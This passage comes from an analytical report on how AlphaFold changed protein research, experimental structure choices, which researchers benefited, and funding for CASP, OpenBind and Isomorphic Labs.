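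The trends for the two groups were similar before 2021, which supports the method. The estimate falls to between 7 and 17 per cent if proteins that share at least 30 per cent of their sequence with a solved relative also count as solved. Research on what the proteins do increased first, with a relative rise of 16 per cent. Research on how they relate to disease rose later but by more. Studies of phenotypes, an organism's visible traits, showed no significant change.

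Hill and Stein also checked which papers cited AlphaFold. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited it about 50 per cent more often than papers on solved ones, which suggests that AlphaFold was at least part of the cause. However, only about 2 per cent of all the papers cited it. If AlphaFold increased research on unsolved proteins by even 16 per cent, about one in seven papers on them would not exist without it. Either most of the biologists it influenced did not cite it, as Hill and Stein suspect, or something else also drew attention to these proteins.

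### No detectable rise in early drug research

Hill and Stein then applied the same method to ChEMBL, a public database of experiments that test whether small molecules bind to a protein, an early step in developing a drug. They estimated a relative increase of 2 per cent for unsolved proteins, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The result is too imprecise to show that AlphaFold had no effect. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 22 per cent to a rise of about 34 per cent, so the true effect could be as large as the one on basic research. ChEMBL has tests for only about 1 per cent of the proteins, and drug companies keep much of their testing private, so a company that used AlphaFold to start work on a new target would probably not appear in the data.

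If there really was no increase, one explanation could be that biologists had already solved the structures of most promising drug targets. Hill and Stein doubt this. They cite an estimate from a US National Institutes of Health programme that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15 per cent. They think it more likely that a structure is not enough to start a drug project. Chemists also want evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease, and biologists have rarely studied the unsolved proteins in enough depth to provide it. On this view, the growth in disease research on these proteins could lead to more drug testing later.

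### New proteins in the PDB

Laboratories can solve more structures without studying a wider range of proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, examined 245,396 PDB entries to see how often laboratories chose an unfamiliar protein. They grouped proteins that shared at least 70 per cent of their sequence. A structure counted as novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group more than a year earlier. The one-year allowance let two laboratories working on a new protein at the same time both have their structures counted as novel.

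Before AlphaFold 2, the share of structures that were novel was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After the release it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. That trend would have lowered the share by about 4 points over the period, so almost all of the gain comes from the share no longer falling. The size of the gain therefore depends on the assumption that the decline would have continued at the same rate.

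Two further results suggest that AlphaFold was the cause. The decline stopped for proteins that AlphaFold predicts with a confidence score of at least 70, and largely continued for the others. Papers that cited AlphaFold studied 38.3 per cent more novel proteins than other papers from the same period. The citation result is weaker evidence, because a laboratory that had already chosen an unfamiliar protein had more reason to use AlphaFold. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that laboratories were reopening after the pandemic and that other AI tools for proteins came out around the same time.

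Sun and colleagues noticed that crystal structures from papers citing AlphaFold seemed to be of lower quality. They measured quality with R-free, a version of the R factor that Helliwell used to test a prediction against X-ray data. To calculate R-free, crystallographers set aside a small part of the data, build the model from the rest, and measure how badly it fits the part they set aside. Structures from papers citing AlphaFold had a higher R-free on average, which means a poorer fit.

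The difference in R-free came from the resolution of the X-ray data, which was poorer in the AlphaFold group. Resolution depends mainly on the crystal and the imaging, so a prediction can hardly affect it. When Sun and colleagues compared structures with the same resolution, the difference disappeared. They concluded that researchers were using AlphaFold on harder proteins. AlphaFold may also have let crystallographers solve structures from poor data that they would previously have had to abandon. Either explanation would lower average quality without making any individual structure worse.

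Sun and colleagues also studied biologists who use structures without determining them. They used a language model to identify papers that probably drew on structural knowledge, then measured the share that dealt with genes whose proteins had no experimental structure. By 2025 this share was 5.58 percentage points above its earlier trend. Using other papers about genes as a comparison group gave a similar increase of 5.22 points. Among human genes that an earlier study had identified as neglected, the increase was 3.24 points.

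This agrees with Hill and Stein's result and does not depend on Swiss-Prot's curators, but the measured share of unsolved proteins could rise without any biologist changing subject. A biologist who was going to study an unsolved protein anyway might add a picture of AlphaFold's prediction to the paper, which would then count as using structural knowledge. Hill and Stein's figures avoid this problem because they count papers on a protein whether or not the papers use its structure.

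### When a prediction tool widens research

Researchers train AI programs on past results, so such programs might be expected to draw scientists towards subjects that are already well studied. Sun and colleagues built a simple model to explain why AlphaFold 2 could do the opposite. A researcher chooses one project, and the projects differ in their distance z from existing knowledge. A protein with no solved relatives, for example, has a high z. The researcher picks the project with the highest expected payoff:

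payoff = h(z) × V(z) − c(z)

Here h is the researcher's estimate of the chance of success, V is the value of succeeding and c is the cost. A prediction tool changes the chance of success, and its benefit at distance z is the ratio of the new chance to the old one:

r(z) = h_after(z) / h_before(z)

If r rises with distance, the tool helps most with unfamiliar proteins and draws researchers towards them. Sun and colleagues call such a tool frontier-expanding. If r falls with distance, the tool is data-reinforcing. It can draw researchers back to familiar proteins even if it makes unfamiliar ones a little easier to study, because a researcher can choose only one project.

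As a hypothetical example, suppose a familiar structure is worth 10, an unfamiliar one is worth 24, and attempting either uses resources worth 1.

| | Familiar protein | Unfamiliar protein | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.50 × 10 − 1 = 4.0 | 0.20 × 24 − 1 = 3.8 | Familiar |
| Frontier-expanding tool | 0.55 × 10 − 1 = 4.5 | 0.40 × 24 − 1 = 8.6 | Unfamiliar |
| Data-reinforcing tool | 0.70 × 10 − 1 = 6.0 | 0.22 × 24 − 1 = 4.3 | Familiar |

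The frontier-expanding tool doubles the chance of success with the unfamiliar protein (r = 2) but raises it by a tenth for the familiar one (r = 1.1), so the researcher switches to the unfamiliar protein. The data-reinforcing tool improves both chances but widens the familiar protein's lead in expected value from 0.2 to 1.7. A researcher who valued the unfamiliar structure more highly, at 26, would choose it without any tool (4.2 to 4.0) but would switch to the familiar protein with the data-reinforcing tool (6.0 to 4.7).

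Sun and colleagues give molecular replacement as an example of a data-reinforcing tool, because before AlphaFold it needed the solved structure of a related protein. They consider AlphaFold 2 frontier-expanding because it can often predict the structures of proteins that have no close solved relative. Hill and Stein's results on starting models fit this view well, since AlphaFold helped crystallographers most with proteins that resembled nothing in the PDB.

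### Evidence that experiments moved closer to known proteins

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about experiments. They followed 530,495 Swiss-Prot proteins from 2017 to 2025 and measured the share of each protein's residues that AlphaFold predicts well, meaning with a confidence score of at least 70. They tested whether laboratories' interest in well-predicted proteins changed after the release relative to their interest in poorly predicted ones, adjusting for differences such as length, number of relatives and earlier research.

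| Outcome | Change for a fully well-predicted protein, relative to one with no well-predicted part |
|---|---|
| All deposited structures | +41 per cent |
| Further structures of proteins already in the PDB | +64 per cent |
| Structures showing a new shape of a known protein | +41 per cent |
| Yearly chance of a first structure | −31 per cent |
| First structure in a group of related proteins | −49 per cent |
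| Structures with a new fold | −62 per cent |

These figures are larger than the typical difference, because few proteins have no well-predicted part and the average protein is 87 per cent well predicted. The difference between the top and bottom quarters of proteins, ranked by the share that is well predicted, is 14 per cent for all structures and 21 per cent for further structures of known proteins.

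It is also doubtful that AlphaFold caused the fall in first structures. Mohnen and Gans repeated the analysis as if the release had happened in 2016 and again found a significant fall, so part of the change was under way before AlphaFold 2 existed. They therefore conclude only that first structures did not increase. The first structures that laboratories produced shifted towards proteins with close relatives whose structures had already been solved.

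Mohnen and Gans explain this with a model in which a prediction makes some experiments easier, as in Sun and colleagues' model, but also reduces the value of an experiment that would mostly repeat what the prediction shows. In the invented example above, suppose that a predicted shape halves the value of the unfamiliar structure, from 24 to 12. Even with the frontier-expanding tool, its payoff is then 0.40 × 12 − 1 = 3.8, which is less than the familiar protein's 4.5, so the researcher stays with the familiar protein.

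AlphaFold 2 does not show how a drug binds or how a protein changes shape, so experiments on those questions lose much less of their value. That would explain why deposits showing new shapes or bound molecules nearly doubled for known proteins with complete coverage. Cryo-EM structures rose by 68 per cent. Crystallography structures rose by an estimated 34 per cent, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so this comparison gives no sign that good predictions discouraged laboratories from using crystallography in general.

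Mohnen and Gans worry about the effect on future AI programs, which will be trained on these structures. A laboratory that solves a new structure receives only a fraction of its value to future programs and ignores the rest when choosing what to study. It may therefore pass over a remote protein whose structure would add new information to the training data. However, the kinds of structures that became more common are also useful for training, because they show bound molecules and alternative shapes, which current programs often predict incorrectly. Mohnen and Gans do not claim to know whether the overall effect on future programs will be good or bad.

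### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the comparisons that the researchers made.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | All deposits before and after July 2021 | Almost unchanged |
| Qian | Very well-predicted proteins and others in the same narrow class | Laboratories moved away from the very well-predicted ones |
| Sun and colleagues | Novel share of structures and its earlier trend | 4.4 points higher by late 2024 |
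| Mohnen and Gans | Well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins | More structures of known proteins, no increase in first structures |

Mohnen and Gans's increase of 41 per cent is consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total, because it describes how laboratories divided their work among proteins, which can change while the total stays the same. Before any adjustments, deposits rose most for the proteins with the poorest predictions. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to the growth of cryo-EM, which suits large proteins and membrane proteins.

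Qian's result is harder to reconcile with Mohnen and Gans's, but the two studies use different confidence thresholds. A protein can have a confidence score above 70 for every residue and still average less than 90. A prediction for such a protein may be good enough to help with an experiment but not to replace it. Mohnen and Gans also report that the fall Qian found was in crystallography, whereas the clearest increase in their own results was in cryo-EM.

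The two studies disagree about novelty partly because they define it differently. Sun and colleagues group proteins that share 70 per cent of their sequence, while Mohnen and Gans use 50 per cent. If a laboratory solved the structure of a protein that shares 60 per cent of its sequence with a solved one, Sun and colleagues would probably count it as novel, but Mohnen and Gans would count its group as already having a structure. Proteins this similar almost always have the same fold. Both studies could be right if laboratories moved from completely unfamiliar proteins towards moderately unfamiliar ones.

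Definitions can't explain all of the differences between the findings. Sun and colleagues found that novelty held up best among proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently, while Mohnen and Gans found that a good prediction did not make a first experimental structure more likely and may have made it less likely. Both results have weaknesses, since one relies on extending a straight line and the other showed a similar fall when the researchers used a false release date. The evidence does not yet show whether AlphaFold made experimenters more adventurous. There is stronger evidence of a shift towards unsolved proteins among biologists who use structures without determining them, because Sun and colleagues found it in one set of data and Hill and Stein found it in another.

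### Which researchers benefited

Another way to measure AlphaFold's effect is to compare scientists who use it with those who don't. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) did this in *AI in Science*, a study for Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group. The group's *Impacts of AI in Science* describes the study as commissioned. The group's web page for the study, also titled *AI in Science*, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind and says the group kept full control of the methods, analysis and report.

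Researchers and laboratories that built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures than comparable structural biologists. Their structures were also more novel and had poorer resolution, consistent with the findings of Sun and colleagues. The effect on papers was much smaller, with researchers publishing 2.5 per cent more and laboratories about 5 per cent more.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched AlphaFold users with similar non-users, but they say they cannot rule out that more productive scientists were more likely to adopt it. They also identify users by their citations, which overstates how many people use AlphaFold regularly.

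An increase this large among users is compatible with a flat total. Sun and colleagues linked 20.5 per cent of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cited AlphaFold 2. If those laboratories produced 47 per cent more structures than they otherwise would have, they raised the total by about 7 per cent, which is hard to spot in fluctuating quarterly figures.

Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared all structural biologists with life scientists in other fields, so that the comparison would not depend on who chose to use AlphaFold. Structural biologists published no more papers than before, but their new projects received 10 per cent more citations, and they published 4 per cent more in high-impact journals. The gap between highly cited and less-cited researchers widened. Highly cited scientists were twice as likely to successfully use AlphaFold in their work, and the lead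 researchers on protein structure papers became more experienced on average.

*AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found a more equal outcome for universities. It divided the top 500 into four groups, each of which had produced a quarter of the biomedical papers in 17 leading journals before AlphaFold 1. The lowest-ranked group's share of structural biology papers then rose from just over 24 to nearly 29 per cent in two years, and reached 30 per cent by 2023. This could be consistent with Yu's result if highly cited scientists at less famous universities gained the most, though neither study shows that they did.

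AlphaFold probably did not cause the whole change in structural biology, because the rise began too early. It started soon after AlphaFold 1 won the 2018 contest, when there was no public database of predictions, and papers in leading journals usually report work that began well before publication. Wider access to cryo-EM may also have contributed. Divakaruni and colleagues found no similar shift in subjects unrelated to proteins, but that would not rule out a change specific to structural biology. Their result for other protein research is more convincing, because the lowest-ranked group's share stayed flat after 2018 until AlphaFold 2, then rose from 26 to 30 per cent in the next two years.

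### Separating the tool from the story

AlphaFold could affect science through its predictions or through its reputation. A crystallographer who uses a predicted structure as a starting model benefits from the predictions, but a student who hears that protein folding is solved might choose another subject even if nobody could use AlphaFold. AlphaFold's reputation may partly explain Cavalli's finding that laboratories hired computer scientists after AlphaFold 1's win in 2018.

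Nearly all the results above measure the effect of AlphaFold itself, rather than the effect of news about it. Hill and Stein compare proteins that gained a first structure from AlphaFold with proteins that already had one, and Mohnen and Gans compare good predictions with poor ones. Anyone who followed the news heard the same story whichever protein they worked on, so comparing proteins cancels out much of the news coverage's effect. This makes the estimates of the tool's effect more reliable, but they would not capture any general fall in enthusiasm for experiments.

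Totals for the whole field combine the effects of AlphaFold as a tool with the effects of the story told about it. Deposits of protein structures did not fall, so the story can't have discouraged many experimenters unless the tool made up for the loss. Yu's comparison of structural biologists with other life scientists also combines the two effects. Structural biologists may have received more citations because AlphaFold improved their work, or because the publicity made their subject fashionable.

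The story became public on 30 November 2020, almost eight months before the tool did in late July 2021. None of these studies uses that gap to measure the story's effect. Mohnen and Gans come closest, but they treat the gap as a possible source of error. In case laboratories might have changed their plans in anticipation, they repeated their analysis with the gap counted as part of the period before AlphaFold 2. The increases in structures became slightly larger, if anything.

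Hill and Stein date AlphaFold's arrival to July 2021 and do not test the effect of the announcement separately. Their main estimates for research papers compare 2022 onwards with earlier years, so the months between the announcement and the release count as "before". Their quarterly figures show that the use of molecular replacement changed only after the release, as expected, because most laboratories did not have the predictions until then. Four structures from the second quarter of 2021 list an AlphaFold starting model, which Hill and Stein attribute to private access or typing errors.

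Counting deposits in the PDB is not enough to separate the effect of AlphaFold's announcement from that of the tool's release, because the typical delay between collecting data and depositing a structure is longer than the gap between the two events. The dates when experimenters collected their data, which the PDB also records, would be a better measure. If the announcement discouraged experimenters, data collection should have slowed from December 2020, particularly for proteins with many known relatives, which they could guess that AlphaFold would predict well. A slowdown that began only after July 2021 would suggest that the tool was the cause.

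Even a clear slowdown during the gap would be hard to interpret. The pandemic was still disrupting laboratories, and growing a usable crystal can take so long that experimenters had chosen many of their proteins before the announcement. Some may also have paused because they expected predictions to become available soon, in which case they were reacting to the future tool as much as to the story. Decisions that people can change quickly, such as which grants to apply for or which laboratory to join, would probably be clearer evidence.

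AlphaFold's database left out proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids. Hill and Stein compared short unsolved proteins on either side of this limit. The story about AlphaFold was the same for both groups, so the comparison should remove most of its effect. Research on the proteins with predictions grew about 14 times more, but this estimate is very imprecise. For 2024 alone, the figure could be anywhere from 2 to 200 times.

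A larger test could compare proteins whose predictions DeepMind released at different times. After the first release, it added about 560,000 predictions to the database in December 2021 and the rest in July 2022, but Hill and Stein, and Mohnen and Gans, use a single date for every protein. Since the publicity was the same for all proteins, the comparison could show how much ready-made predictions mattered. It would probably understate AlphaFold's effect, because laboratories with enough computing power could run the public code themselves without waiting for the database.

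## Funding after AlphaFold

AlphaFold's reputation may also have influenced funders. The evidence comes mostly from individual grants and deals, and from the reasons applicants, governments and companies gave for them.

### How CASP lost its grant

CASP nearly ran out of money less than five years after AlphaFold 2 won it. Since 2012 it had relied on a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to the University of California, Davis, which runs the center that collects the predictions. The grant paid $638,701 in fiscal 2020, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction* (2020). NIH renewed it the next year at $638,990. It paid the same amount in fiscal 2024, the last year of payments, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The grant expired on 31 May 2025.

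CASP's organisers had asked NIH for about $800,000 a year to continue, but NIH did not answer, and staff received termination notices in mid-2025. Google DeepMind then made a one-time gift to keep CASP running for about 12 months.

US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between mid-2020 and mid-2025 while the grant stayed flat, so the $800,000 the organisers asked for would only have restored the grant to its 2020 value.

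The 2026 round went ahead, and 186 groups had submitted predictions partway through the season, according to CASP. It is unclear who paid for the whole round. If DeepMind's gift took over when the grant ran out, the gift would have ended around the middle of the modelling season, before the assessment and the conference. CASP still credits the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of NIH that had funded the contest, on its website. But the credit may be left over from the old grant, so it does not show that NIH resumed funding.

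### Whether "solved" cost CASP its money

CASP may have lost its grant because its organisers had called the problem solved. A reviewer could reasonably ask why the public should keep paying for a contest that had achieved its purpose.

Soon after the 2020 contest, however, AlphaFold 2's success was a reason for NIH to give CASP more money. In 2022 the agency gave CASP an extra $297,890, equal to almost half its yearly grant, for a project described in NIH's *Prospective analysis to determine model accuracy performance and boundaries* (2022). DeepMind had by then released close to a million predicted structures. CASP's team planned to wait for laboratories to publish experimental structures of the same proteins, then measure how accurate the predictions had been and how well AlphaFold 2 had estimated its own errors. They also wanted to know how accuracy depended on factors such as the quality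 of the experiment and the number of related sequences. They argued that experimenters had established ways of checking a structure, while users of predictions had little more than the program's own estimate.

The 2021 renewal is weaker evidence. The project summary in NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021) treats 2018 as the latest round and describes predictions as "still seldom competitive with experiment", so the applicants wrote it before they knew the 2020 results. One of the project's aims was to encourage better methods for refining models, a category CASP dropped in 2022.

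NIGMS also continued to support related work. In July 2021, Bigler (2021), a science writer for the institute, praised CASP and similar contests for helping researchers evaluate their methods objectively. In fiscal 2025, the institute awarded $501,000 to James Holton at the University of California, San Francisco, according to NIH (2025). According to the summary published by NIGMS, Holton had argued that accurate predictions would produce "a firehose of testable hypotheses", and that experimenters should now concentrate on the last ångström between predicted and actual positions. In August 2026, NIH renewed a $1.9 million award to Brian Pierce, who models how immune receptors recognise their targets, according to IBBR (2026), the Maryland institute where he and Moult work.

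The main rival explanation is that CASP's grant expired at a bad time. NIH's grant-making slowed in 2025 as the Trump administration cancelled awards and held up reviews. In *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, the science writer Chen describes researchers turning to other sources of money because of the upheaval at NIH. This explanation fits the fact that NIH left CASP's request unanswered rather than rejecting it. It also explains why the payments stopped in 2025 rather than soon after 2020, when people began calling the problem solved.

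A general slowdown does not explain why CASP's application was among those that waited. Holton's award shows that NIGMS made some new grants that fiscal year, although it may have made that one before the disruption began. If money was short, officials could have given CASP a low priority because they thought its main work was done. The reviewers' score would help identify the cause, but NIH does not publish scores. A high score without an award would point to the slowdown. On the available evidence, the slowdown is the more likely cause.

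### OpenBind and the case for paying for data

Britain's OpenBind project is a clear example of scientists using AlphaFold to argue for a new public dataset. It aims to measure how small molecules bind to proteins, which drug designers need to know and current programs often get wrong. The UK government announced up to £8 million for the project in June 2025, in *UK to become world leader in drug discovery*. The work takes place at Diamond Light Source, the national synchrotron, which is a ring-shaped machine that produces very bright X-rays. Over five years, OpenBind is supposed to generate more than 500,000 structures of proteins with small molecules attached, and to measure how strongly they bind. By the government's figures, this would be 20 times as much as all the public data from the last half-century.

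The announcement does not mention AlphaFold, although Hassabis endorsed the project in it and Baker and AlQuraishi are among the lead scientists. AlQuraishi compared OpenBind with AlphaFold when the first data were released, in Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* (2026), using the dataset reading of the ImageNet comparison. He said that AlphaFold 2 had depended on decades of experimental structures in the PDB, that no equivalent yet existed for proteins and drugs, and that OpenBind aimed to create one.

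OpenBind is closer to ImageNet than the PDB was in how it will collect data. Frank von Delft, one of OpenBind's leaders, pointed out that experimenters had always produced data as a by-product of pursuing their own scientific questions. OpenBind will instead choose experiments for their value to AI, much as Fei-Fei Li's team chose categories and paid people to label pictures.

AlphaFold's weaknesses are also part of the case for OpenBind. The project's scientists argue that even the best programs, including AlphaFold, struggle with targets that differ greatly from their training data, according to pharmaphorum's *OpenBind unveils its first AI model for drug discovery*. Diamond Light Source describes AI's impact on drug discovery as "muted" and mainly blames the shortage of data. CASP's 2024 results support the first claim but only partly support the second, because groups ranked drug molecules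 badly even when they had the experimental structures. OpenBind's measurements of binding strength may help with that.

The project is far from its target of 500,000 structures in five years. Its first release contained 800 measurements made in seven months, or about 114 a month. Meeting the target would take about 8,300 a month, roughly 73 times as many. The rate should rise, because the team spent part of those seven months setting up its equipment. Funding would also have to increase, because £8 million divided by 500,000 is only £16 per structure. Repeat structures of one protein cost less than the first, but surely not that little. The government presented its £8 million as a start and planned to ask companies and philanthropists to invest as well.

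### Paying for models and contests

Other funders have paid for computing power rather than data. In October 2026, David Baker's Institute for Protein Design announced nearly 7 million hours of computing time from the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, whose co-president Jensen Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia. If these are hours on single graphics processors, they equal about 800 processors running for a year, far more than DeepMind needed to train AlphaFold 2. The institute will use the time to train protein design models, which it plans to release openly. UW Medicine's *Institute for Protein Design receives AI computing power* (2026) credits accurate structure prediction with helping to change medical research but does not name AlphaFold.

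Meng Xiangfei is chief scientist at the Tianjin supercomputer center that shared in the 2026 CASP wins. Meng told 毛 and 杨 that the results showed what supercomputing and AI could do together for the life sciences, and that researchers were already using the models to screen antibody drugs. Meng has a professional interest in supercomputing, but these comments show that a good CASP result can also support a case for public computing.

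Companies have begun to pay for contests. Adaptyv, a company with an automated protein laboratory, offered free tests of more than 5,000 protein designs in its *Protein Design Competition*, held in September and October 2026. Anthropic and Adaptyv put in over $1 million for the tests, and Anthropic added over $1 million in Claude credits. Testing alone therefore cost more than NIH used to give CASP in a year. CASP avoids this expense by using other people's experiments. Anthropic has a commercial reason to sponsor the contest, since entrants learn to use its product.

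Scientists were already running contests modelled on CASP long before AlphaFold existed. Bigler mentions CAPRI, which tests predictions of how proteins bind to other molecules, and CAFA, which tests predictions of what proteins do. AlphaFold's win may have made the format more attractive to sponsors, and the founders of the Virtual Cell Challenge told Chen that CASP was their model.

### Isomorphic Labs and private investment

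The largest sums have gone to Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded within Alphabet in 2021. It was formed to commercialise AlphaFold, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026). It raised $600 million in spring 2025, its first outside investment (Fortune, 2025). It raised another $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion that November. The $7.7 billion total is about 12,000 times the annual value of CASP's old NIH grant, and nearly half the estimated $17 billion cost of the structures in the PDB when AlphaFold 2 won CASP.

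Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, reports that the two rounds of 2026 were the largest in biotechnology that year. Most of the investors were private, but the British government joined both rounds through its Sovereign AI Fund. Digital Watch's *UK backs Isomorphic Labs to strengthen sovereign AI and drug discovery* says Isomorphic builds on AlphaFold's scientific foundations. The government also pays for open data through OpenBind, which has Isomorphic as an industry partner, so it owns a stake in a company that could profit from that data.

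In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced that its drug design system, IsoDDE, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how small molecules bind to proteins. The system also estimates how strongly the molecules bind, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). But IsoDDE is proprietary, so outside scientists cannot check it as freely as they could AlphaFold 2.

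In its May announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) cited partnerships with Novartis, Lilly and Johnson & Johnson, and Hassabis spoke of a "mission to solve all disease", but the company did not mention AlphaFold. Investors committed billions on the strength of a bold promise before the company had tested a drug in people, as sociologists of expectations would predict. AlphaFold probably helped mainly by making the promise believable, because Hassabis had already delivered on one that many scientists thought was out of reach.

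### What had reached patients

When it raised the $5 billion in November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported good preclinical results for its own cancer and immunology projects and for its partners, but clinical trials had not yet begun. Hill and Stein also found no rise in early drug research on newly predicted proteins. Both are reasons not to assume that better structures quickly lead to more drugs.

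Other companies are further along, but their progress is weak evidence about AlphaFold. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest was zasocitinib, on which the FDA expected to decide in early 2027. Nimbus discovered it using physics-based simulations and machine learning, and people disagree about whether zasocitinib should count as an AI drug. Two earlier candidates had failed, one in phase 1 trials and one in phase 2.

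The tracker also lists the FDA's estimates of how many drugs pass each phase: about 70 per cent for the first, 33 per cent for the second and 25 to 30 per cent for the third. Multiplying them gives the chance that a drug entering trials will pass all three:

0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 = 0.058

0.70 × 0.33 × 0.30 = 0.069

At these rates, a company would need to start trials of about 15 to 17 drugs to get one through. A molecule that fits its target unusually well might do better than average. But many drugs fail because the target matters less to the disease than expected, and a more accurate structure does not prevent that.

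### The case for focused teams

AlphaFold has also influenced ideas about how to organise research. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi called DeepMind's approach "fast and focused" and asked which other problems might suit it. He wrote that public funders were already willing to spend heavily on grand challenges, but usually spread the money over many institutions, as the US programme to determine protein structures had done. He thought it made sense to try a few concerted efforts organised like DeepMind's, and suggested that some problems in climate science might be suitable.

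He also warned that experienced staff, close coordination and a narrow goal are "great for answering questions but not for asking them". He argued that in most of biology the interesting part is deciding what to ask, and that structure prediction was a rare exception. He thought reorganising all research this way would be short-sighted.

AlQuraishi's account of which problems would attract DeepMind can help a funder decide when a focused team is suitable. The problem needs a clear measure of success, machine learning must be the main difficulty, and there must be plenty of data covering most of the cases that matter. Predicting what a protein does fails the first condition because protein function has no agreed definition. Predicting how drugs bind fails the third because the data is unrepresentative and much of it belongs to companies. OpenBind is a consortium that is trying to fix this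 data problem. Its ten lead scientists come from universities and other organisations in Britain and the United States, so its founders have followed AlphaFold's example more on data than on organisation.

The case for focused teams relies heavily on one success. Nobody knows how many similar teams have failed, because a company can drop a project without telling anyone. AlQuraishi similarly noted that DeepMind may have tried many approaches to AlphaFold 2, but outsiders would hear only about the one that worked. Some funders are trying to make failures more visible. According to Chen, Impetus Grants, which supports research on ageing, has arranged for the journal *GeroScience* to publish its grantees' negative results.

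DeepMind's team also started with a question that other people had spent decades defining. Moult told Chen that CASP exposed as "duds" several ideas that had excited predictors and that they would otherwise have pursued for years. A funder who paid only for the final team would not have supported this slower work, which cost NIH relatively little each year.

A team built to solve one problem may have no purpose once it succeeds. In summer 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team, according to Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. Others had moved to Isomorphic or to different projects at Google, many of them more than a year earlier. In 2020, AlQuraishi had predicted that DeepMind would run out of large, well-defined problems in biology and split its people among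 smaller ones.

Moult told Randolph that the decision was "not surprising", because DeepMind had picked a problem where success would be clear, and had succeeded. This is partly an advantage for a funder, since the money can go to something new, but someone still has to maintain what the team leaves behind. DeepMind has kept AlphaFold's database and prediction server online, and biologists now depend on a company to keep them running.

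### Other reasons the money moved

AlphaFold's link to funding is clearest in some of the smallest grants. In 2022, NIH gave a laboratory at the University of California, Davis $100,000 for a computer system. The only justification in NIH's *RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold modeling* (2022) is that the two programs offered promising opportunities for an existing project.

| Funding | Amount | What it pays for | AlphaFold's part in the justification |
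|---|---|---|---|
| NIH computing supplement, 2022 | $100,000 | Equipment | Main reason, along with RoseTTAFold |
| NIH supplement to CASP, 2022 | $297,890 | Tests of predictions | Supplied the predictions to test |
| NIH award to Holton, fiscal 2025 | $501,000 | Better experimental methods | Accurate prediction in general |
| OpenBind, 2025 | Up to £8 million | Data and a model | Cited later, as a precedent and for its limits |
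| Huang Foundation gift, 2026 | Nearly 7 million hours of computing | Models | Not named |
| Isomorphic Labs, 2025–26 | $7.7 billion | A company's models and drug projects | Origin of the company, and a standard to beat |

Isomorphic is the hardest case to judge because its funding coincided with a boom in AI investment. Several of its backers, including Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Abu Dhabi's MGX, have also put large sums into AI companies outside biology. They might have funded an AI drug company even without AlphaFold, though perhaps not Isomorphic. Jensen notes that the November round came while the wider AI industry was in turmoil, which suggests that investors saw something particular in Isomorphic. That could have been AlphaFold's record, unpublished results from the company's drug projects or Alphabet's support.

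The timing also does not show what persuaded investors. Isomorphic took no outside money until more than four years after the 2020 contest and about six months after the Nobel Prize. If the contest alone had persuaded investors, they could have invested much sooner, but Isomorphic may not have needed their money because Alphabet owned it.

Interest rates complicate any comparison over these years. US rates were close to zero from March 2020 to March 2022, rose above 5 per cent in 2023 and began to fall in September 2024. This matters a great deal for drug companies, which may wait ten years or more for a product to earn anything. The value today of a payment F that arrives in ten years is:

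F / (1 + r)¹⁰

A payment of $1 billion due in ten years is worth about $905 million today if investors require a yearly return of 1 per cent, and about $614 million if they require 5 per cent. Changes in the required return could therefore have made investment in AI drug companies rise in 2021, fall in 2022 and recover later, even if investors' opinion of AlphaFold never changed.

The pandemic affected public and philanthropic money too. In their 2021 application, CASP's organisers offered to model coronavirus proteins. OpenBind produced its first data with a consortium that looks for antiviral drugs, and its planned targets include Covid-19, dengue and Zika. Some of the interest in funding science faster also began with the pandemic. Chen groups Impetus Grants, which decides within three weeks on awards of up to half a million dollars, with Fast Grants, which paid for Covid-19 research.

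Industrial policy is another reason for the funding in Britain. The government presented OpenBind as a source of economic growth and national influence over AI, and the fund that invested in Isomorphic exists to support British AI companies. AlphaFold made protein science an obvious choice, but without it, some of this money would probably still have gone to other kinds of AI projects.

Researchers could measure AlphaFold's effect on funding more systematically by using NIH's published project summaries. They could compare funding for protein modelling with funding for similar subjects before and after November 2020, and again after the tool's release in July 2021. They could also count the projects whose summaries mention AlphaFold, but this would probably exaggerate its influence. Applicants tend to cite whatever reviewers are excited about, and a laboratory that cited AlphaFold when requesting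 a new computer in 2022 might have requested one anyway.

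## Attempts to repeat AlphaFold's success in other fields

Scientists in several fields now say they want an "AlphaFold moment". The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, runs a contest for predicting how cells behave. In *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), the institute describes its aim as "the AlphaFold and ImageNet moment" for cell modelling.

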